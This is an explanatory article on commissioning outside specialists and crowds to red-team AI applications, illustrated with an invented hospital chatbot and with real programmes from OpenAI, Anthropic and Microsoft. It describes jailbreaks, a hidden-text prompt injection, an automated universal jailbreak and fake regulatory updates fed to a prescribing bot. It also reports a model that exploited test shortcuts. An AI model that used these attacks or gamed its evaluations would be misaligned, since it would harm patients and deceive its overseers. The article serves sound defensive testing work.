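# Testing AI applications with outside specialists and crowds under confidentiality agreements

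## What external testing of an AI application involves

In external testing, people outside the organisation behind an AI application attack it, usually with permission, to find its failures before a real attacker or a customer does. The outsiders may be a dozen specialists, such as physicians or security consultants, or a crowd of hundreds who compete for prizes. They usually sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which limits what they may reveal, because they may see unreleased products, trade secrets and harmful output. AI companies took the practice from software security and had to change it, mainly because AI models fail differently from ordinary code.

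### Models and applications

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as algorithms and statistical models that learn from data to make predictions or decisions. A system combines one or more models with other components, such as data inputs, hardware, software and interfaces. An application is a system in the form customers use. It includes the developer's instructions to the model, the records the model can read, the tools it can use and the filters on inputs and outputs.

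The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (Ahmad et al., 2023) describes how OpenAI added the image generator DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT, where a language model wrote the requests that the image generator received. The language model also served as a safeguard. OpenAI reports checking that it refused or rewrote any request that broke policy before the request reached the image generator. A product that used the same image generator without this step would lack that protection.

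The same model can be safe in one product and unsafe in another. Suppose a model gets the dose of a medicine wrong once in a thousand answers. Pharmacists using it in a drafting tool check every dose against a reference, so they would catch the error and lose only a minute. If patients read the same answer in a chatbot at home, nobody would check it. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) points out that traditional safety engineers would find this obvious, since they judge a self-driving car against particular roads, speed limits and weather. The paper calls this "downstream" safety. Work on the most capable general models is mostly "upstream", which means it tests, for example, whether a model will explain how to make a bomb, regardless of who is using it and for what.

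Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took the point further in March 2024, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example is the phishing email, a message that lures someone into opening a malicious link. The email may be an ordinary note about a deadline. The harmful content is on the linked page, which the model never receives, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. A reply from May 2024, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects that some safety measures do belong in the model and that blanket rules either way are unhelpful. The reply seems right, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of it. They accept that a few kinds of output are harmful whatever anyone does with them, and they put overreliance on medical advice outside their argument. The dispute matters less than it might seem for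 a company that rents its model, because such a company usually cannot retrain the model but can fix the application.

Some failures exist only in the full application, not in the model alone. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a healthcare case study, describes one in which memory from one patient's session leaks into another's, so the system recommends tests based on the wrong person's history. The cause is careless separation of sessions on a service shared by many customers, so testing only the model would not expose it. The study rates this risk as possible, with moderate impact. It also warns that these ratings change with the design. For example, once a developer hardens the interface against hostile prompts, hijacking a session may become an easier way to attack the system. Test results therefore apply only to the version of the product that was tested.

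### A hospital chatbot, and three kinds of attack vocabulary

In this invented example, a hospital group plans a chatbot for its patients. The chatbot explains laboratory results in plain language, answers questions about medicines, and books appointments, but it must not diagnose or prescribe. The group rents the underlying model from a supplier, writes its own instructions for it, connects it to patient records, and adds its own filters. Before launch, 12 outside specialists, some clinicians and some security testers, and an invited crowd of 200 people will attack the chatbot.

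Fierce Healthcare's *Hartford HealthCare, K Health launch PatientGPT* reports on a real chatbot for patients in Connecticut with much the same functions and the same ban on diagnosing and prescribing. According to HealthLeaders, the hospital group ran a pilot and two studies under institutional review boards, the committees that oversee research on people, and analysed 200 patient interactions for quality and safety. Checks like these show how a chatbot treats patients who ask ordinary questions, but they are weaker evidence of how it responds to somebody trying to break it.

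Red teaming means trying to break an AI application with its owner's permission. A 2023 US executive order, which Ahmad and colleagues quote, defined it for AI as organised testing that looks for weaknesses in a system, often under controlled conditions and together with the developer. For example, a tester might try to get a hospital chatbot to send visitors to a car park that closed last year.

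A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards should block. For example, if the hospital has told its chatbot to discuss only hospital business, the chatbot might refuse a plain request for a limerick about pirates but write one when the tester says it is for the noticeboard in the children's ward. A jailbreak is universal if it works across many requests. The noticeboard story would be universal if it also got the chatbot to produce recipes, horoscopes and other content the hospital meant to exclude.

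Prompt injection works through material that the application reads. For example, a tester uploads a referral letter that contains, in white type on a white background, an instruction to end every answer with the word "pineapple". If the chatbot's answers then end with "pineapple", the model has treated text in the document as an instruction. An attacker could use the same method to try to make the chatbot list another patient's appointments. An undated explainer from the trade outlet SC Media calls this "indirect" injection and uses "direct" injection for a user's own attempt to override the application's instructions. Because the direct kind overlaps with jailbreaking, it is less confusing to use "prompt injection" only for the indirect kind.

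### Who takes part, and what they can lose

The sponsor is the organisation that commissions the test, here the hospital group. It risks a delayed launch and the loss of its patients' trust. It is most exposed in the weeks between finding a flaw and fixing it, when a leaked report would show attackers how to exploit the flaw.

The model's supplier has different interests from the sponsor, because it rents the same model to many customers. A jailbreak found through the hospital's chatbot may also work in a bank's chatbot, so the supplier will want to hear of it early and privately. The supplier may also have done a good deal of testing itself. OpenAI reports that more than 260 physicians across 60 countries have reviewed over 600,000 outputs of its models, and that physicians led several rounds of red teaming on its own healthcare product. Such testing is useful to a hospital choosing a supplier,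 but it cannot cover the instructions, records and booking tool that the hospital adds afterwards.

Specialists sell their knowledge and judgement, and they mostly risk their reputation and their freedom to talk about what they found. Some work through a testing firm, which employs them, signs the contract and answers for mistakes. A firm that leaks a client's secrets will struggle to find new clients, and clients may doubt its competence if it misses a flaw that an amateur finds within a week of release.

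A crowd platform recruits testers, receives their reports and handles the prizes. It needs both sponsors and testers, so it suffers if secrets leak or if testers come to believe that it rejects valid reports to save money. Crowd testers usually have the weakest position. They are paid by result, so weeks of work can earn nothing, and a tester who breaks the rules may lose an account or face a legal claim. Ahmad and colleagues warn that thinking like an adversary and handling harmful content can cause psychological harm to anyone who does this work. They also note that testers who see a model early may gain an unfair lead in research or business over people outside the test.

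Patients sign no agreement and don't help plan the test, but a wrong dose or an exposed record would hurt them more than a breach of contract would hurt the people who signed.

### Four arrangements

In a commissioned specialist test, the sponsor chooses the testers, pays for their time and tells them where to look. The testers get paid whether or not they find a problem, so they can spend a day confirming that a feature works as intended. The hospital's 12 specialists work on these terms.

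A bug bounty is a standing offer of money for reports of flaws that meet published rules. In an invited bounty, the sponsor or its platform decides who may take part, so the sponsor can check people and have them sign confidentiality agreements before they see the product. The hospital's crowd of 200 works this way.

An open competition admits anyone who enters. Ahmad and colleagues cite Twitter's 2021 algorithmic bias bounty and the 2023 Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge as examples of public arenas for prizes and challenges. Entrants can still agree to rules, but a secret shared with everyone who enters is hard to keep, so the format suits products that are already public better than those still in development.

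Outside researchers also test AI applications without being asked by the company. In January 2026, the security research firm Mindgard tested a chatbot from Doctronic, a startup in a Utah pilot that lets an AI system renew certain prescriptions without a doctor's direct sign-off. According to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026), the researchers fed the chatbot fake regulatory updates. It accepted the false claims that the authorities had suspended COVID-19 vaccines and that the standard dose of the opioid OxyContin was 30 milligrams every 12 hours, triple the typical level for most adults. Doctronic told Axios that it appreciates researchers who help with such testing.

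In their defence, the company and the state office overseeing the pilot stressed that Mindgard had tricked Doctronic's public-facing tool, according to The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026). This is a fair point, because a system for renewing prescriptions may have checks that a public chatbot lacks, but an outsider who can reach only the chatbot cannot find out. A commissioned tester under an NDA generally gets more access than uninvited researchers do, but gives up some control over what is published.

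### From penetration tests to red-teaming networks

Commissioned tests and bounties both come from software security. In a penetration test, a company hires someone to break into its systems within an agreed scope and then report how they did it. The tester surveys the target, scans it for weak points, exploits one and sees how far into the systems they can get. Bug bounties opened this work to people the company had never met.

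These methods assume that the same input produces the same output, but an AI model's output can vary. SC Media observes that an attack on a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next with nothing changed. A tester can still run the same attack a hundred times and report how often it works, so SC Media goes too far in concluding that reproducible attacks are impossible. A successful attack can also give the attacker access, as well as produce bad text, if the application can open records or operate tools. Ordinary penetration testing and AI red teaming overlap for such applications, and the hospital needs both.

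Microsoft set up an internal AI red team in 2018, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's own baddie team 'attacked' more than 100 generative AI products*. In February 2022, OpenAI invited 23 external researchers to look for flaws in DALL·E 2, the predecessor of the image generator described above, before its release. One of their main suggestions was to restrict the first release to trusted users. OpenAI followed the advice, as Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) reported, and about 400 people had access at first. OpenAI soon loosened the restriction, and by 18 May it was adding up to 1,000 people a week, according to its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022). The testers also found "visual synonyms", requests that got past the defences against sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before release.

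The Financial Times (2023) found that GPT-4's outside testers each spent 10 to 40 hours on the language model over several months. Most of those it interviewed earned about $100 an hour, and at that rate a tester made $1,000 to $4,000. One tester, the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo, raised a practical difference between a model and an application. The system he had tested was frozen, with no memory and no ability to learn, and he asked what would happen once someone gave it access to the internet.

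Later in 2023 OpenAI replaced one-off recruitment with a standing pool, the Red Teaming Network. OpenAI's (2023) open call sought experts in more than two dozen fields, including healthcare, law, chemistry and child safety. Applicants did not need experience with AI. Members might work as little as 5 to 10 hours a year, and OpenAI would choose whom to call on for each project and pay them for their time. They worked under NDAs, and projects could stay confidential indefinitely, but members could still publish their other research. OpenAI said it had published many earlier findings in its system cards, the reports it issues alongside new models. Ahmad and colleagues claim independence as one benefit of outside testers, because it reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest. The Network offers only limited independence, since OpenAI selects the testers, pays them and largely decides what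 the public learns.

### Practice in 2026

By 2026 the larger developers were using several testing arrangements at once. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to give government institutes in the United States and Britain access to their models for testing before release. The agreements concern national security and large-scale risks to public safety, so this is upstream testing in McDermid and colleagues' sense, and the hospital group would learn little from it about its own chatbot.

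Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance is closer to the hospital's problem. Siva Kumar (2026) announced it on 27 July for the company's AI Red Team in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, reasoning that finding many of the most serious failures takes specialist knowledge, or familiarity with a language or region, that no internal team has in full. In the first of the Alliance's two parts, Microsoft has made unrestricted gifts, with no required results, to 18 university laboratories on six continents. The Alignment Research Group at New York University received $25,000 (NYU, 2026). Microsoft has not disclosed the size of the other gifts, but if they are similar, the total is about $450,000, which would help a small laboratory but would not pay for much testing.

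These gifts don't fit neatly into any of the four arrangements. The laboratories choose their own questions, as independent researchers do, but their money comes from a company whose products they may criticise. The second part of the Alliance is a more familiar arrangement, a network of specialists who will take part in red teaming where Microsoft's staff lack the expertise. Microsoft was still building that network in July, and its announcement included no terms for pay, confidentiality or publication.

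## Deciding whether outside testers are needed, and which kind

A hospital group has bigger gaps in its expertise than Microsoft and less money to fill them, so it needs to know what outside testers add and when they are worth the price. Ahmad and colleagues claim that external red teamers discover new risks, stress-test safeguards, supply specialist knowledge and give an independent view. The paper comes from an interested party, OpenAI, which runs these tests, gains public trust from them and chose which examples to report.

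### What outsiders add

One example of a new risk came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model that can hold a spoken conversation. During testing, it occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI already knew that a voice generator could help fraudsters impersonate people, but here the imitation was accidental. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes the remedy, a separate program that cuts off the output if it doesn't match an approved voice. In OpenAI's own tests, this program caught every meaningful deviation, and about 4% of its alarms in English were false. OpenAI warns that the program may end more conversations than necessary in other languages.

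This discovery is good evidence for having people explore a new kind of product by hand, but weaker evidence for hiring outsiders to do it. The system card says only that it happened "during testing". Ahmad and colleagues credit red teaming, but neither document compares the outsiders with OpenAI's own staff, who might have heard the same thing if they had spent as many hours talking to the model.

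The case for stress tests is stronger. The outsiders who found DALL·E 2's "visual synonyms" showed OpenAI that it was wrong about its own defences. How much such a test proves depends on how hard the testers tried. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how experts at the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, then used a coding tool to build software that reapplied it at every turn of a conversation. Testers who only typed requests by hand would have underestimated the danger. A hospital told that the filters held should therefore ask who attacked them, for how long and with what tools. Even a good answer leaves some doubt, because the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, concedes that the most dangerous attacks may come to light only after release, when many different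 people start probing the product.

As an example of specialist knowledge, Ahmad and colleagues cite the scientists who assessed how well OpenAI's o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments and handle questions of laboratory safety. This benefit matters most to the hospital, because a security tester can get the chatbot to recommend a wrong dose without realising it is wrong. As models improve, fewer people have the expertise to spot their errors. Any nurse would notice a crude error, but it may take a clinical pharmacist to judge a plausible answer about three interacting medicines. The Frontier Model Forum also reports a shortage of people who combine deep knowledge of a field with skill at drawing out what a model can do. The hospital could get round this by pairing a security tester, who can provoke errors, with a pharmacist, who can recognise them.

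Ahmad and colleagues make a reasonable argument for independence but give no example. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports a keynote by Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the testing organisation Humane Intelligence. She criticised the present arrangement, in which companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a case that Ahmad and colleagues do not. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI retrained a copy to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Outside assessors then spent several weeks reviewing the method and results. They could not force any changes, but OpenAI revised the final procedure in response and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

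The gpt-oss review is also a useful model for a sponsor that can't let outsiders run the test. OpenAI chose a review because few organisations outside the major developers could have repeated the experiment. A hospital might choose one because it can't legally show outsiders a particular system. An outside pharmacist could still read the internal test plan and point out that it has no questions about pregnancy.

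### Cost and expiry

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that external red teaming takes a lot of time and money, and that organisations with fewer resources may be unable to do it at scale. OpenAI's test of GPT-4o ran from early March to late June 2024, with 10 testers at first, then 30, then 65 in each of the last two phases. If 12 specialists worked the same hours for the same typical pay as the GPT-4 testers, they would cost the hospital between $12,000 and $48,000. That estimate excludes the cost of staff to prepare the test, read the reports and fix the flaws, and experienced clinicians may charge more.

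The results also go out of date, because a later update may remove a flaw that the testers found or introduce another. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) lists three changes that may prompt a repeat: changes in infrastructure, in the application's code and in the threats it faces. The hospital should add updates to the model it rents, because the supplier may make them without changing the hospital's code.

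The best reply to both objections is to turn each finding into an automated test. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI did this for DALL·E 3. Human testers first explored the image generator freely and found gaps in several areas, including misleading images and pictures of self-harm. OpenAI then had GPT-4 write many more requests like the testers' successful ones, and used GPT-4 again to grade whether the safeguard had refused or adequately rewritten each request.

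The hospital could copy the procedure on a small scale. Suppose a paediatrician finds that the chatbot gives an adult dose when a parent asks about a child but forgets to mention the child's age. Staff could write 300 versions of the question with different medicines, phrasings and languages, and run them whenever anything changes. The paediatrician's afternoon of work would then protect patients from that kind of mistake for years, but the hospital would still need people to look for new kinds.

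*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that automation pulls evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. Checking that an answer includes the words "ask your pharmacist" is much easier than checking that a frightened patient would understand it. The paper's advice to compare automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample applies here too, although it covers tests of what models can do and leaves out red teaming.

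Human review can change a test result substantially. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, first estimated about 13 hours for GPT-5.4, according to OpenAI. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the test, and excluding those reduced the estimate to about 6 hours.

### The charge of "security theater"

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) accept that red teaming finds real flaws in AI systems. They argue that presenting it as the answer to every possible risk makes it security theater, which reassures people without protecting them. They studied 104 research papers and six red-teaming exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, as well as a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference.

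Feffer and colleagues found little agreement on what red teaming covers. Of the six exercises they examined, some had a specific target, such as risks to national security, while others just asked people to find "harmful" behaviour. Examples of the harmful output became public in only half of the cases. All six exercises uncovered problems, but none led to a decision against releasing the model, and the developers often described their fixes in too little detail for an outsider to tell whether they had worked. They also cite a survey of people at leading AI companies, 98% of whom agreed that such companies should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models.

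A developer that finds a flaw and repairs it may be right to release the model, so the lack of refusals isn't necessarily a bad sign. The missing details matter more, because without them nobody outside the company can tell whether a flaw was repaired or ignored. The same study also offers evidence in favour of red teaming, which in every case revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. But the study covers only six exercises, chosen because reports of them were public, so it can't show how common either outcome is. Feffer and colleagues also say that companies may do more than they disclose.

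*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) makes a different complaint, that most AI red teaming looks only for technical flaws in models. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) partly answers it by describing how Microsoft's internal team tries to imitate real attacks on complete products, though Microsoft, like OpenAI, is reporting on its own work. Sponsors can address the complaint because they decide how their tests are set up. The hospital could give its testers the whole chatbot, including the booking tool and a set of invented patient records, and ask them to make it harm a patient by any route they choose.

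Feffer and colleagues also list questions for sponsors, several of which would help the hospital avoid a test that is only for show. Before the test, the sponsor should write down which harms it is looking for, how much risk it will accept and how it will judge success. It should also name the person responsible for each repair and decide who can stop the launch. Feffer and colleagues point out that internal teams may never recommend blocking a release because of conflicts of interest, while external teams may recommend it but usually can't enforce it. The hospital could settle this by giving its medical director, who does not run the chatbot project, authority to delay the launch.

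### Staff, specialists, crowds and machines

A sponsor can get test attacks from four sources, and will usually use more than one. Ahmad and colleagues suggest using internal staff early, partly so that they can tell the outside testers where to look. This also saves money, because staff can catch obvious faults, such as a broken login page, that several outside specialists would otherwise spend paid time reporting.

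Automated attacks use software, often another AI model, to write and send large numbers of hostile requests. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) reports that these methods had produced many attacks but little variety. They tended to repeat known tactics or invent new ones that did not work. OpenAI tried to correct this by training an attacking model with rewards for both succeeding and differing from its earlier attempts, and it reports more varied attacks that still worked. By 2026 the distinction between human and automated attacks had become less clear, as the British attack on GPT-5.5 shows.

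| Source of attacks | Finds | Tends to miss | Costs | Exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal staff | Flaws in early versions; mistakes in instructions, filters and connections that they built or know well | Problems that follow from assumptions they share with the designers; errors in fields they don't know | Salaries, and time taken from other work | Least, because nobody new sees the product |
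| Outside specialists | Errors that only an expert would recognise; attacks that take days to develop | Flaws outside their fields; the odd things ordinary users do | The most per person: $12,000 to $48,000 in fees for 12 people at GPT-4 testers' rates | Unreleased features, documents and findings, to a few named people |
| Crowd | Common flaws; unusual phrasings, languages and habits | Complex attacks; wrong answers that look right to a layperson | Prizes, platform fees and many hours of sorting reports | The product, to hundreds of people, with leaks harder to trace |
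| Automated attacks | Variants of known attacks; old flaws that return after an update | New tactics; harms that software can't score | Set-up, computing and human checks, but little for each repeat | A stored collection of working attacks; more if an outside firm runs them |

The cost column is partly guesswork because sponsors publish so little. None of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined had complete public figures. Sponsors sometimes published hourly rates for crowd workers, but not their spending on experts. Feffer and colleagues argue that releasing these figures would carry little risk and would help other organisations plan their own tests, which seems right.

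A sponsor that hires outside testers takes on the risk of their mistakes as well as the risk of leaked secrets. OpenAI has reported that Irregular, an outside firm testing its models' hacking skills, misconfigured an environment it had meant to keep offline, which let the models reach the public internet.

### How many people it takes to find a flaw

Simple arithmetic shows why the hospital wants both specialists and a crowd. Suppose each of *n* testers independently has the same probability *p* of finding a flaw. Each tester misses the flaw with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so at least one finds it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The hospital and the percentages that follow are invented.

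Suppose the chatbot will cancel another patient's appointment if the user claims to be that patient's husband, a flaw that anybody might find. If each person has a 5% chance of finding it, the probability that at least one of the 12 specialists does is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. For the crowd of 200, the probability is 1 − 0.95²⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%.

Some flaws take medical knowledge to spot. For example, the chatbot might assure patients that two medicines are safe together, which is true for most people but not for those with failing kidneys. Most crowd testers would find this answer helpful and move on. If each crowd tester has a 0.1% chance of catching the error, the chance that at least one of 200 catches it is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18%. If each specialist has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one of 12 does is 1 − 0.8¹², or 93%. A crowd would need about 2,700 people to do as well. Adding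 the crowd of 200 to the 12 specialists raises the chance only from 93% to 94%.

The 93% figure applies only if all 12 specialists have the relevant knowledge, but the hospital's 12 include security testers. If only six are clinicians, and only they have the 20% chance, the figure falls to 74%. So the hospital should count how many specialists could recognise each kind of harm, because that number matters much more than the total.

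Real testers are seldom independent. They read the same online guides, try the same famous jailbreaks and follow the same instructions. In an extreme case, the 200 crowd testers use only ten approaches, and everyone who uses the same approach gets the same result. The crowd is then equivalent to ten independent testers, and its chance of finding the 5% flaw drops from near certainty to 40%, which is lower than the 12 independent specialists' chance.

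Shared circumstances have a similar effect. Suppose there is an even chance that the hospital's instructions steer everybody away from the booking tool. If they do, nobody finds the appointment flaw; otherwise, each tester has a 10% chance of finding it. The average is still 5% per person, but 12 testers now find the flaw only 36% of the time, and a crowd of any size can't do better than 50%.

Feffer and colleagues found signs of this clustering among crowd testers, who typically had 30 to 50 minutes for a task and tended to concentrate on risks where a harmful output was easy to get. Harder risks may have gone untested. Specialists can cluster too, especially if they trained together or work through the same firm's checklist. Assigning testers to different features, languages and types of patient reduces the overlap, but Feffer and colleagues note that detailed instructions can bias testers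 towards the problems the sponsor already has in mind, while vague ones may produce findings with little relevance to real use. The hospital could assign half of each tester's hours and let testers choose what to test in the other half.

By the same arithmetic, if 12 people find nothing, the sponsor has good evidence that no flaw is obvious to people like them, but much weaker evidence against flaws that each of them had only a small chance of noticing.

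### Choosing specialists

The choice of specialists should start with the possible harms. Ahmad and colleagues recommend pairing each area of testing with the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" The answers differ by product. OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own for GPT-4, while experience with misleading and biased images mattered more for DALL·E 3.

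The hospital might ask whether the chatbot could persuade a patient with chest pain to wait for an appointment. To test this, it would need an emergency doctor or a nurse who answers urgent calls. The hospital might also ask whether a user could read a former partner's test results, which would require a security tester and perhaps somebody who works with victims of domestic abuse. Any of these people may be more useful than a renowned cardiologist with no interest in chatbots.

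A range of backgrounds and languages among testers matters for the same reason that independence does in the arithmetic. GPT-4o had more than 100 outside testers. Together they spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries, and their fields included chemistry, law, child safety and anthropology. But the testers reported their own expertise, and these figures don't show that anybody tested the model thoroughly in all 45 languages. The hospital needs testers for the languages its patients speak, including any in which only a few hundred patients would use the chatbot, because an error in those languages could go unnoticed for months.

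Feffer and colleagues add that sponsors can introduce bias by handpicking experts, and that the people most likely to suffer from bad outputs are seldom included. They recommend involving such people directly. A patient with poor eyesight who relies on a screen reader could test the chatbot in ways a consultant might not think of.

### Conflicts of interest and pay

Specialists should not test the chatbot if they helped design it, own shares in the model's supplier or sell a competing product. Milder conflicts are harder to avoid in a small field, where the best-qualified people have often worked for several of the companies involved. The hospital should ask candidates to declare their clients, investments and research funding for the past few years, and decide which conflicts it can accept. It can also ask a testing firm for its written rules. SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could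 assist with biological threats, has published principles it follows in every assessment, which build on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

Early access also gives testers a head start, a subtler conflict that Ahmad and colleagues call "picking early winners". A consultant who tests the hospital's chatbot in March could be advising a rival hospital on a similar one by June. It makes more sense to let testers use their general skills but not confidential details, and to change some of the testers each time so that the advantage doesn't always go to the same people. Banning testers from working in the field would drive away the best of them.

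Pay should not depend on the result. OpenAI says it offers all the outside organisations that assess its models either direct payment or free use of the models, and that neither depends on what they find. It adds that some assessors decline the money on principle. Paying for a clean report is obviously risky, but paying specialists for each flaw also discourages them from checking features that turn out to be sound. An hourly rate or a fixed fee avoids both problems and lets specialists test the dull areas that crowds working for prizes neglect.

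A testing firm paid a fixed fee may still want to be hired again, so if it depends on one large client, it has a reason to be lenient. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum organising the first contributions. This would make assessors less dependent on the company they are assessing, but they would still depend on the industry as a whole unless somebody outside it controlled the spending. The hospital can apply the same idea internally by having its patient-safety committee choose and pay the testers, so that the chatbot's managers have no say in who is rehired.

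### Legal duties

In the European Union, the main text on outside assessment is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign the code must have independent outsiders assess their models for systemic risk, meaning the large-scale harm that the most capable models might cause. A company may skip outside assessment only if it has already shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it has made reasonable efforts to find suitable evaluators and failed. The evaluators need relevant technical expertise and must follow strict rules on security and confidentiality, and the company must give them adequate access.

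The Frontier Model Forum describes a shortage of qualified people, so the second exception could matter a good deal. The duty is also narrow. In a statement on a Future of Life Institute site, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter describe the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

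The hospital group rents its model rather than providing one, so the code does not oblige it to hire outside testers. It should still ask its lawyers whether rules on health care or medical devices require an outside review. If its supplier has signed the code, the group can ask what the supplier's evaluators tested, then spend its own money on testing the rest.

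## Running a crowdsourced test

Crowd testers mostly look for what the rules reward. So before its 200 testers start, the hospital group has to decide who may enter, what they may attack, what counts as a success, how the prizes work, how long the test runs, what a report must contain and who judges it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had two crowds test the same type of safeguard under different rules.

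### Anthropic's two trials

The safeguard was a pair of filters called Constitutional Classifiers. They read a user's messages and the model's answers, and block material that could help somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic first had an invited crowd test them, on terms set out in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* (August 2024). *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405, chosen for their available time, experience and ethical judgement. About 183 took an active part.

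These testers tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 a report, depending on how many answers they got. They sent 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. Anthropic estimates that the testers spent 4,720 hours, with a likely range of 3,242 to 7,417.

Anthropic then held an open challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with a demonstration version of Claude. The challenge had eight levels, each with a forbidden question. Four teams passed all eight and shared $55,000. One team used a single universal jailbreak, one used what HackerOne calls a borderline-universal jailbreak, and two used several separate jailbreaks.

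Anthropic changed too many other things between the trials for the results to show that an open crowd succeeds where an invited one fails. The filters in the invited bounty were a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a real product. Before the February demonstration, Anthropic built a version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but HackerOne does not specify how strict the demonstration's filters were. The demonstration also had eight questions instead of ten, and its advertised prizes went to the first to finish instead of to every good report. Looser filters alone could explain the four wins. The February result does show that thousands of hours of failed attempts against one version don't prove the method can't be beaten.

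### Who may enter

In September 2025, *From bugs to bypasses*, a post by the UK's AI Security Institute and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), discussed the choice between open and restricted programmes. The two agencies broadly welcomed bounties for jailbreaks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. But they warned that sorting the reports could take a lot of work, and they left open how public such programmes should be. According to the post, open programmes bring in more varied reports, while invitation-only ones make risk easier to control. The agencies suggest a hybrid in which anyone may take part but trusted testers get extra access.

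Professional Security notes that the agencies' advice builds on the institute's experience judging a large public competition on Gray Swan's Arena, a commercial testing platform. The institute also helped sponsor that competition, so it is not an independent observer.

The platforms have an even greater stake in how these tests are viewed. Parsons (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, responds to the agencies on behalf of Intigriti, a bounty platform where he is chief operating officer. He describes four levels of openness. Anyone can read about a public programme, while only registered users can see a registered one. Outsiders can see a summary of an application programme, but only accepted applicants get the details. Only invited testers can see an invitation-only programme. Parsons argues that restricted programmes may attract scarce AI specialists more reliably, but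 that many testers learn the work in public ones. That seems true, and it also serves Intigriti's interests because the company sells all four types. HackerOne has a similar interest in the February challenge. It published a participant's praise for the "high return on investment" but not the cost of running the challenge.

The best argument against choosing testers by their qualifications is that the top tester on Gray Swan's original Arena, launched in September 2024, was a lawyer from Melbourne (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). But Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says fewer people can do this work now, because companies have moved from chatbots to agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, and setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill. Fredrikson sells access to skilled testers, so he benefits if they seem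 scarce.

A contest that HackerOne and Hack The Box ran in September 2025 gives him some support. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 504 people registered for its 11 challenges and 217 solved at least one. Almost all of them solved the easiest challenge, but only 74 solved the hardest. Of the 93 who solved fewer than ten challenges, only one solved the hardest.

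The hospital's chatbot is not yet public, so an application programme suits it. The hospital would probably learn more about applicants from a short practice task than from their job titles. It should also invite more people than it needs. About 45% of those invited to Anthropic's bounty became active, as did about 43% of those registered for the HackerOne contest, although the two used different definitions of "active". At the 45% rate, if the hospital invited 200 people, about 90 would become active. With 90 testers instead of 200, the crowd's chance of catching the error about patients with failing kidneys would fall from 18% to 9%, by the earlier arithmetic. To get 200 active testers, the hospital would need to invite about 450 people.

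### What testers may attack

The AI Security Institute judged a public red-teaming competition that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes it as the largest up to that point. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to make agents break their rules. The agents ran on 22 models and worked in 44 invented settings with simulated tools. In one example, a tester got a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records.

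More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, about 3.4% of the total, and every model failed repeatedly on every kind of forbidden behaviour. The reported success rate is higher, at 12.7%, because it counts successes per session with a model, and a session can contain many attempts. A sponsor should decide which rate to report before the test starts.

Attacks typed straight into the chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, while prompt injection succeeded in 27.1%. The tasks were not identical, so the route of attack may not explain the whole gap, and Fredrikson says developers have since made their models substantially more robust. Even so, a hospital that only let its crowd type messages might not test the attacks its chatbot is more vulnerable to, so testers should also be able to upload referral letters and other documents.

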